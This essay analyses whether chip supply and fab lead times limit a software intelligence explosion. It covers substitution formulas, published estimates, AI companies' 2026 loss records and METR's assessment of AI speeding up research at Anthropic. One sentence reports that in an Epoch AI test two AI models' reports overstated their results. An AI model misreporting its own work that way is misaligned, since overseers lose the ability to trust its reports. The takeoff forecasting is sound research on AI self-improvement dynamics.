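AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it, and that takes chips. A skeptic would argue that once AI has made these experiments as efficient as possible, adding researchers won't help much. Ideas also get harder to find, so each further gain takes more experiments than the last.

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs, which here are research labor L and compute K:

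F = [aL^p + (1 − a)K^p]^(1/p)

F is the total research input, a is the weight given to labor, and p measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. At p = 1, either input can fully replace the other. At p = 0, more labor always helps, but each addition helps less than the last. When p is negative, a shortage of one input limits what the other can achieve, and the limit is lower the further p is below zero.

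Suppose that a is 0.5 and that L, K and F all start at 1. If K stays fixed, F grows with labor as follows:

| Research labor | F if p = −0.5 | F if p = −0.2 | F if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | No cap |

The last row follows from the formula because, when p is negative, L^p shrinks toward zero as L grows, which leaves F = 0.5^(1/p). F therefore approaches 4 for p = −0.5 and 32 for p = −0.2. If p were −0.5, a thousandfold increase in labor, the low end of the workforce estimate above, would bring research input close to its cap of 4.

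Fab lead times affect the software loop through K, because the cap is proportional to it. In the middle case of the previous section, the compute stock grows 5.5-fold in three years without new fabs. If compute for experiments grew equally fast, the cap would too. But AI researchers also run on chips, and a company that moved half of its experiment chips to running them would halve the cap.

A cap on research input prevents lasting acceleration, but progress could still be very fast for a while. Suppose that software efficiency has been doubling every 4.5 months, that research input jumps straight to a cap of 32 times its previous level, and that each doubling of efficiency then halves the growth rate. Efficiency would at first grow 32 times as fast as before, then return to its old pace after five doublings. Those doublings would take about six months, compared with almost two years at the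 old pace. With a cap of 4 times the previous level, two doublings would take about five months instead of nine. The example exaggerates both bursts because it assumes an unlimited workforce.

### Estimates of how well labor can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure how easily compute can replace people in AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If companies can easily replace people with chips, they should use much more compute per employee when compute becomes relatively cheaper.

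The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ, is 1/(1 − p). If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute limits how fast research can go, however much labor is added, while above 1 labor replaces compute well enough that there is no such limit. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways and got 2.58 and −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers add nothing without extra compute.

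The two estimates differ so much because they measure compute differently. The higher estimate counts raw compute, which became far cheaper relative to wages. Companies used much more of it per employee, as one would expect if it could replace labor. The lower estimate counts how many experiments a company could run on its research compute if each were as large as its largest training runs. Those runs grew so much that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments.

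Accounting for the size of the largest training runs lowers σ from 2.58 to about zero. It should make no difference if raw compute is the right measure, so the drop is evidence against the higher estimate. But the lower estimate depends heavily on the assumption that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, which Whitfill and Wu made because they had no yearly data on research compute. The assumption itself keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

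The higher estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell to 0.89, just below 1. With equal weights, that corresponds to a p of about −0.12 and a cap of over 300. The margin of error includes 1, so it's unclear whether there is a cap at all. The dataset has only 27 observations, so I would not put much weight on either estimate. The study is more useful for showing that the disagreement depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

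*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithms improve only through experimental compute. Extra research labor therefore has no effect, which the paper acknowledges rules out a software-only explosion. The paper forecasts AI's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

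Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. A success rate of 80% on such tasks would come seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. These delays follow from assuming that a shortage of chips limits software research as well as training, so they aren't evidence that it does. Whitfill and colleagues checked their model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizons rose with training compute roughly as predicted. But the algorithms within each family were the same, so the check can't show whether better researchers could make up for fewer experiments.

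An appendix adds human researchers to the model, with p = 0. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. Labor in this version still doesn't grow as AI improves, so there is no software loop. The appendix takes its numbers from Ho and Whitfill's estimates for OpenAI, with a weight of 0.67 for labor and an r of 0.95 when labor and compute grow together. If AI did the research and compute stayed fixed, only labor would grow, so r would fall to 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64, and progress would slow down. Removing the cap is therefore not enough to make progress accelerate. Estimates of r need to measure the effect of labor alone, as Forethought's estimate of 1.2 is meant to.

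More recent evidence counts against the assumption that only compute matters. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that progress at Anthropic became about twice as fast without faster growth in training compute. The figure comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an AI evaluation group, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson still considers compute bottlenecks "very plausible", because a doubling is also compatible with a speed-up capped at four or six times.

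### Getting more research out of the same chips

Forethought researcher Tom Davidson gave his main replies to the compute objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was responding partly to Epoch AI, which had used an estimate from US manufacturing that corresponds to a p of about −0.4 and a cap of about 6. Economists' estimates of p for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to caps of about 2 to 100.

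Davidson doubts that such numbers apply to AI research. In typical studies, the ratio of labor to capital changes by a factor of about two, while a software explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. Finally, companies tend to substitute one input for another more easily over long periods, once they have reorganized their work, and AI might reorganize its work within weeks. The narrow range of the data makes the estimates less reliable but doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. The other two points suggest a higher p for AI research.

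Davidson replies that researchers can run smaller experiments and predict how the results will carry over to large models. AI companies already do this to some extent. He also argues that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers can now run fewer experiments of nearly that size than they could ten years ago. If such experiments were essential, he reasons, progress should have slowed.

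This is good evidence that researchers don't need many full-size experiments. It is weaker evidence that they could manage with a fixed amount of compute, because the compute available for experiments grew enormously over the same decade. An experiment on a few hundred chips may be small next to a frontier training run, but it would have been a large project a few years earlier. When compute is growing, small experiments have to shrink only relative to the largest models. On a fixed stock of chips, a company that wanted to run more experiments at once would have to make each one smaller in absolute terms.

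Davidson also expects AI to choose experiments better, since it could come up with better ideas, design more informative tests and stop those that are going badly. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee at their company, rather than the typical one. If so, better researchers alone would speed up progress about as much as the manufacturing estimate allows for unlimited labor. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but there is some direct evidence that AI can help choose experiments. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

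I find this reply more convincing than the appeal to smaller experiments because it doesn't depend on small models behaving like large ones. But even choosing experiments perfectly would eliminate only the wasted ones. Someone would still have to run the useful ones, and there may be more of those as ideas get harder to find.

More efficient algorithms could also let a company do more research on its existing chips. If a model takes half as much compute to train, the company can run twice as many experiments with models of the same ability. K in the formula would then grow even if the number of chips didn't, which undermines the assumption behind the cap.

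Whether this works depends again on how large the experiments need to be. If each has to use, say, 1% as much compute as the largest training run, better algorithms make the models from both the experiments and the final run more capable, but they don't let the company run more experiments. The company could make its final runs smaller and use the spare compute for research, but its models would be weaker in the meantime. Efficiency gains therefore add the most where smaller experiments already work, so the two replies mostly succeed or fail under the same conditions.

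Davidson guesses that p lies between −0.2 and 0, which means a cap of at least 32. He bases this largely on his judgment that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. Someone who doubts that judgment has little reason to accept his range. He also argues that it makes little difference which value in the range is right until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table above, however, a thousandfold increase in labor gives a research input of 10 at p = −0.2 and 32 at p = 0. That gap would matter from the start if full automation brought that much labor at once.

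He put the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute, which counts both chips and algorithms, within a year and without more hardware. At the recent pace that Forethought reports, a doubling every three months, that increase would take about four years. Davidson and Houlden gave a 60% chance to three years of progress, which is not much less. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless concern about compute explains much of the difference.

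### Algorithms that only pay off in large training runs

Some software improvements help large models a lot but small models very little. If most important advances are like this, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could have trouble finding them, and would gain less from those they found.

Josephson (2025) made this case in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter. His team reviewed the development of language models and tested several improvements on a small one with 165 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Three methods that work at any size together cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson roughly estimates that advances dependent on scale account for perhaps 99% of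 all the gains so far.

A company limited to small experiments might have dropped multi-query attention, for example, which reduces a model's memory use. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not much of a problem, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. But better researchers might have worked out from theory that memory would become a problem, without running a large experiment.

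The 99% figure depends almost entirely on one invention, since nearly all the scale-dependent advances Josephson found were the transformer and its descendants. His team tested only one small model, so it relied on published work to classify larger advances. The team also left out improvements made after the main training, which often need less compute. DeepSeek's V3 model is evidence for both sides of the argument. Clever algorithms made up for a shortage of chips, and its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. But the most important of those algorithms worked best in large training runs.

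Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms make an explosion less likely but thinks the effect is small. His argument is about how companies measure progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better algorithms in 2026. If the old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the measured gain is about 3.3-fold, but part of that gain exists only because the new training run was larger. The company can exclude this part by testing the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the gain that doesn't depend on extra compute is 2.5-fold.

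The numbers are made up, but even a modest correction could matter. Efficiency gains multiply, so r depends on their logarithms, and reducing the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers r by about 24%. That would lower Forethought's central estimate from 1.2 to 0.9, below the threshold for acceleration, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 1.4, still above it.

Davidson expects the actual correction to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, so training runs have little time to grow between measurements. This reasoning applies to estimates based on companies' internal data. The published estimates of r cover much longer periods in which compute grew enormously, so they could need a larger correction.

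His proposed test also leaves out how the company found the 2026 algorithms. It measures how well they work at the old scale, but researchers may have discovered them only because they had more compute for experiments. Davidson's post on the METR report raises a related concern, that some new algorithms may emerge only at new scales. A company that stopped scaling up could therefore run out of new gains sooner, even if it kept all its past ones.

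Scale could still increase, since existing fabs would continue to add chips and a company could use more of its chips for a single training run. Whitfill and colleagues assumed in one of their checks that training takes only a tenth of the compute used for research and development. In that case, a company could make its largest run several times larger without new chips, but it would have to give up many experiments.

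## What AI companies' own records show about software and chips

Most estimates of how far software can progress without more chips rely on old public data or on assumptions about how companies use compute. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their own records, and METR reported on Anthropic after seeing internal data. The records show that software progressed quickly, but they don't show that it would have progressed as quickly with fewer chips. They also contain much more information about training finished models than about the experiments that led to them.

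### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it practices tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing them well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for AI companies and published OpenAI's figures.

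GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record. In their fit, which leaves out the unreleased model, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly 4 to 10 times.

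The exact ratio is uncertain. OpenAI tested 13 models on a small set of text from its own codebase. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a bend in 2026. But if the newer tokens hold more text, each is harder to predict. Uncorrected figures would then understate the progress made before 2026, and the true ratio would be below seven.

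Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss record and argued that loss alone is a poor basis for limits, partly because it misses everything a model gains from RL. The table compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared.

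| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement therefore doesn't mean AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR noted that OpenAI's capability scores had not accelerated nearly as much.

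Among Anthropic's released models, the decline in loss accelerated much less. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It fell by 0.013 from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Fable 5.2 that autumn, a rate of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year. Loss fell steeply only among the unreleased models, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year, but three models over three months are too few to establish a trend.

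The Sonnet models are mid-sized and the Fable models are larger, so part of the drop between them also comes from the difference in size.

### Why a falling loss doesn't identify its cause

Loss falls when a company finds better algorithms or prepares better data, but also when it simply trains a larger model for longer. Suppose that loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is a constant. To go from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's with the same algorithms and data, OpenAI would have needed

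(0.904 / 0.761)^(1/α)

times as much compute. That is about 31 times if α is 0.05, but only 5.6 times if α is 0.1. OpenAI's compute stock, growing 2.2-fold a year in value, would have increased about sevenfold between the two models. Depending on α, more chips could explain all of the improvement or only part of it.

The sudden change in early 2026 could have come from chips or software. A company can save up compute and use it for one unusually large run. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI may have put its growing stock of compute into RL and serving customers during those years, then returned to larger pretraining runs. Better algorithms could produce the same curve.

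What counts as software progress is also in some doubt. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten, and that most of this progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. This matters for the role of chips because companies now make some of their training data by running existing models. A gain from such data looks like software progress if one counts only the compute for the final training run, but the company also used compute to make the data.

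### Small training runs and large research budgets

Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and many used considerably less. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan attributed this to fast algorithmic progress, which has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. He thought a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, which matters for laws that use that number as a threshold.

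Anthropic confirmed on social media that the figure includes RL as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the training compute of frontier models, points out that "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP while several smaller Opus models used less. If so, the strongest models of 2026 are weaker evidence for small training runs than the statement suggests.

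The upper limit on compute is still good evidence that algorithms have greatly reduced the compute needed for training. Outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Claude, so they had probably also underestimated how much Anthropic gets out of each operation. But an upper limit for most of one year's models isn't enough to calculate the size of the gain, which would require the compute used for each model, including the older ones.

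The size of a final training run may be a poor guide to how many chips a company needs. A processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, performs about 3 × 10^21 in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 of them for three months. If a company owns 500,000 such processors and uses half of them for research all year, that research uses about 3 × 10^27 operations, over 30 times as many as the final run.

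If new chip deliveries stopped, this imaginary company could still train its next model, but its researchers would be short of compute for the experiments they use to work out how to train it. Kaplan makes the same distinction. He calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it.

By September 2026, Anthropic had begun to publish how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three measures of AI development, along with the share of research done by AI and the oversight of AI agents. This is the right kind of data for separating final runs from research. But Anthropic presented its numbers as a snapshot, and explaining a change in the pace of research requires knowing how research compute changed. That depends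 on total compute as well as research's share of it. If research always gets half of a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, research compute also grows 2.5-fold a year.

### METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR examined more directly what caused the faster progress. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October 2026. They reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, along with training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

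Their estimate that progress had doubled ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. Adding unreleased models had the opposite effect in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), raising an estimate based on Anthropic's capability scores from about 1.7 to 1.9.

After ruling out faster growth in training compute, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Redactions in METR's report make the 80% figure hard for outsiders to check. Much of the published evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI progress may be faster than in messier work.

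If AI did double the pace, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress in capabilities comes partly from software and partly from larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all of the acceleration. If software used to provide half of the progress, its contribution must triple for the total to double, from 0.5 to 1.5, while hardware's stays at 0.5. If software used to provide two-thirds, its contribution must grow 2.5-fold.

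Cotra then accounts for experiments. She assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so software progress is proportional to the square root of labor when compute stays on its previous trend. She allows for a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much research labor. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so she puts the current increase in labor at perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times, which is surprisingly close, though people don't judge their own productivity very well.

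### Tadepalli's reply on research compute

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute did not grow faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this assumption. When AI lets researchers write and test many more ideas, a company has good reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but not experiment compute.

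Tadepalli uses a version of the labor-compute formula from the previous section, in the case where more of either input always helps:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labor and C is compute for research. Suppose that AI multiplies effective labor by K. The benefit of one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/C)^0.55, so it rises when labor grows. If compute always costs the same and the value of progress doesn't change, the company should add compute until L/C is back where it was. It therefore multiplies C by K as well, and progress rises by

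K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

Based on the exponents, AI labor accounts for 55% of this increase on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% covers both, AI labor accounts for 44% of the total acceleration (0.8 × 55%), research compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

For K = 4, research would go four times as fast. If the company had kept compute on its old path, the speed-up would have been 4^0.55, or about 2.1.

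The assumption that extra compute always costs the same is important, and it's probably false. To get more compute, a company can buy chips, which were scarce in 2026, or take them from training and paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli accepts this weakness. By his calculation, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubled.

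That 80% leaves out the other causes, however. It is AI's share of what AI and research compute explain together. If other causes still account for 20% of the total, the formula gives these results for a fourfold increase in labor:

| Cost of an extra unit when research compute doubles | Increase in research compute | AI's share of the total speed-up | Research compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
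| Unchanged | 4.0× | 44% | 36% |
| 15% higher | 2.8× | 50% | 30% |
| 50% higher | 2.0× | 57% | 23% |
| Doubled | 1.6× | 62% | 18% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.5× | 64% | 16% |

AI's share of the speed-up returns to half if the cost rises by only 15% per doubling. A rise of that size seems likely with chips as scarce as they were in 2026, so Tadepalli's headline claim that AI caused less than half of the speed-up is fragile. His broader point holds up better, because research compute explains almost a fifth of the speed-up even when the cost doubles each time, and METR's summary figure does not include a separate share for it.

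Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was slow to move its chips. AI would account for 80% of the joint effect only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He finds this hard to believe because dividing up compute is a constant concern for Anthropic. Other formulas would also change the result. If labor and compute are worse substitutes than he assumes, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold per doubling.

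He argues from what Anthropic had reason to do and has no measurements of its research compute. The interviews give his argument some support. One researcher told METR of being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", with code no longer a constraint. But METR also expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the following 12 months. Tadepalli explains this by saying that Anthropic can keep adding compute. If so, avoiding a bottleneck depends on the supply of chips.

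METR may have credited AI with the effect of the added chips because the chips became so useful only once AI could use them. That is sensible for estimating what would have happened without AI. But to judge the effect of fab lead times, we need to know what would have happened without the extra chips. In the example with K = 4, AI can be the reason for the whole fourfold speed-up even though almost half of it would disappear if the company couldn't get more compute.

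### What AI contributes to new ideas

The researcher's remark about ideas is consistent with a test reported in Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). AI models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the human method was not new to them, so their results are weak evidence of whether AI can invent such methods.

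This is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where people can choose the promising ideas and leave AI to write the code and run the experiments. If AI helps mainly with coding and running experiments, each researcher can test more ideas, which raises the demand for chips, as Tadepalli supposes. AI that was better at choosing ideas could reduce the number of experiments needed.

One test can't settle which kind of help is more common. It covered a single method, and its budget of a few thousand dollars is tiny next to a frontier company's research budget. The models may have lacked good ideas or enough compute to recognize them. Repeating the test with ten times the budget would help distinguish these explanations. If the results hardly improved, the models' ideas would be the more likely problem.

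### Measurements that would separate software from chips

OpenAI's most useful addition would be the training compute of each model on its loss curve. Outsiders could then estimate how much of the fall in loss since February 2026 came from larger runs. OpenAI should also list the compute used to make training data separately, or some of the gain from chips would still look like better software.

For Anthropic, it would be total research compute in each quarter since 2024. Tadepalli's formula predicts that if AI made labor four times as productive and chips were easy to get, research compute should have risen to about four times its old trend by late 2026. If it stayed close to the trend, his explanation would fail and METR's 80% would look much more plausible. Research compute at 1.5 to 2 times the trend would fit the bottom three rows of the table, where both matter but AI matters more.

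Even that record would leave some doubt about cause and effect, because companies give more chips to the projects they expect to succeed. A company could get better evidence from an experiment that gave similar research teams the same AI tools but different, randomly assigned amounts of compute, and compared their progress over several months. Under Tadepalli's formula, a team with half the compute should progress 73% as fast (0.5^0.45). A result close to 50% would mean that chips limit research almost completely, while one close to 100% would mean that a software intelligence explosion could advance far before it needed new fabs.

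## How fab lead times slow the hardware feedback loop

If faster AI research needs more chips, AI can help supply them by designing better ones (the chip technology loop) or by helping to build more fabs (the chip production loop). Even the technology loop has to wait partly for construction.

### Better chips from existing fabs

Engineers start designing a chip by deciding what each part should do. They write out its logic, check it in simulation, and lay out its billions of transistors and the wires between them. Then they send the finished layout to the fab, a step called tape-out, and the fab makes the masks that carry the pattern. The first wafers come back months later. If tests reveal a serious fault, the engineers correct the design and wait for another set of wafers.

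AI could speed up almost everything before tape-out, because that work happens on computers, but it can do much less to speed up what comes after. Suppose a design takes 24 months before tape-out and another 12 for the first wafers, testing, one correction and the start of volume production. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the total falls from 36 months to about 14, which is only 2.5 times as fast overall. Catching more faults before tape-out would shorten the second part too, since each correction avoided saves another production run in the fab.

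Better chips add little to the total compute stock until the fab has made many of them. Suppose the stock is 1.67 times the past year's sales, as before, and every AI wafer switches overnight to a chip with twice the compute. The stock would be 23% larger after six months than with the old chip, and 37% larger after a year. Including the 14 months of development, one trip around this loop takes roughly two years in the example, compared with about three months for training a new model.

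Improvements that need new machines take longer still. A better layout, a more efficient way of doing arithmetic or a fix for a common defect can use a fab's existing machines. Smaller transistors usually need a new process with new machines, and TSMC says a new process takes five to seven years. If the improvement is to the lithography machine itself, ASML has to redesign and build the machine before any fab can install it.

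Chips could in principle become much better. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, limits ordinary computing to roughly 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, more than a million times the 10^13 or so that today's chips achieve. Much of the 200-fold gain would probably need new processes, and therefore new or heavily rebuilt fabs. The estimate also covers only energy efficiency, whereas in 2026 buyers were mainly short of chips. A cheaper way to make the same chip would ease that shortage without improving energy efficiency.

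### What a lag does to growth

The chip production loop depends on money as well as labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more compute, which makes AI more capable. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour if it could do a knowledge worker's job, and much of that money would go into making more chips. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than for the software loop, because doubling the number of chips doubles the compute for both training and running AI.

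A simple equation shows how a delay affects such a loop. Let K be the compute stock, and suppose that new compute arrives in proportion to the stock that existed L years earlier, when buyers placed the orders:

K'(t) = a·K(t − L)

L is the lag (in the research formulas above it stood for labor), and a is the strength of the loop, meaning how much new compute each unit of the earlier stock brings in per year. If K grows at a steady rate g, the stock L years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gL), so

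g = a·e^(−gL).

The growth rate appears on both sides because the delay has a larger effect when the stock grows faster. The faster the growth, the smaller the stock was when the orders went out, compared with its size now.

The table shows solutions to this equation for several lags. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the chip industry. In the weaker loop, a = 0.693, so the stock would double every year if there were no lag.

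| Lag | Doubling time, a = 0.693 | Doubling time, loop ten times as strong | Increase in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years | 0.1 years | 10× |
| 0.3 years | 1.2 years | 0.24 years | 5.0× |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 0.46 years | 3.4× |
| 1.5 years | 1.8 years | 0.59 years | 3.0× |
| 3 years | 2.4 years | 0.93 years | 2.6× |

With a three-year lag, a loop ten times as strong grows only about 2.6 times as fast, and one a hundred times as strong only about 4.5 times as fast. Very profitable chips would therefore speed up growth much less than proportionally. Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving applies the same kind of model to a whole economy in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He concludes that when lags are long, stronger reinvestment raises the growth rate only logarithmically.

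Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit for AI research. When research is fast compared with the time τ it takes to develop a new model, the loop's growth rate approaches ln(R)/τ, where R measures how much each improvement helps later research relative to how much harder further progress has become. Raising R from 10 to 100 doubles this rate, and so does halving the development time.

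Steady growth rates also leave out the period just after the loop strengthens, which matters most for takeoff. Suppose that the stock has been growing steadily with a three-year lag and the loop suddenly becomes ten times as strong. For the next three years, the stock grows 2.4-fold, as it would have done anyway. One year after the larger orders begin to arrive, the stock is 3.3 times as large as it would have been, and three years after they begin to arrive, it is 6.2 times as large.

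The right value of L depends on which of these effects is being estimated. Steady growth depends on the average delay between spending and output, which the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts at about half the construction time because builders commit materials gradually. A fab with a three-year lead time might then behave more like the 1.5-year row. The response to a surprise depends on the full three years, because builders can't install machines until the building exists.

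The model omits the growth that existing fabs and better designs can provide. Scarcity also raises prices, which strengthens the loop, though the table suggests that this alone does little. Anticipation probably matters more, because the lag has its full effect only when demand is unexpected, and TSMC already builds to its customers' forecasts. If investors predict a takeoff three years ahead, the fabs open when AI companies need them, and the main cost of the lag is the money tied up during construction.

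These omissions are large. With a three-year lag, the equation produces the recent growth of 2.5-fold a year only if *a* is about 14, meaning each unit of compute brings in 14 more every year. Recent growth must instead have come mostly from better chips, wafers that used to go to other products, and investors who spent ahead of demand.

The calculation also omits possible supplier delays, which would instead lengthen the doubling time. If chipmakers everywhere want to expand at once, suppliers may have to enlarge their own factories before they can equip the new fabs. An extra year's wait would raise L from three years to four and the doubling time from 2.4 years to 2.7.

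### How far AI could shorten the lag

John Coleman, an engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the US, gives one of the more pessimistic estimates in *John Coleman's Shortform*. His baseline is SEMI's forecast that capacity for chips at 7 nm and below will grow by 14% a year. He estimates that if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, capacity would grow by 17% to 18% a year over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots were available too. After three years, capacity would be only 8% to 11% higher than without the AI. He is fairly confident about the bottlenecks but calls the size of the speed-up a guess.

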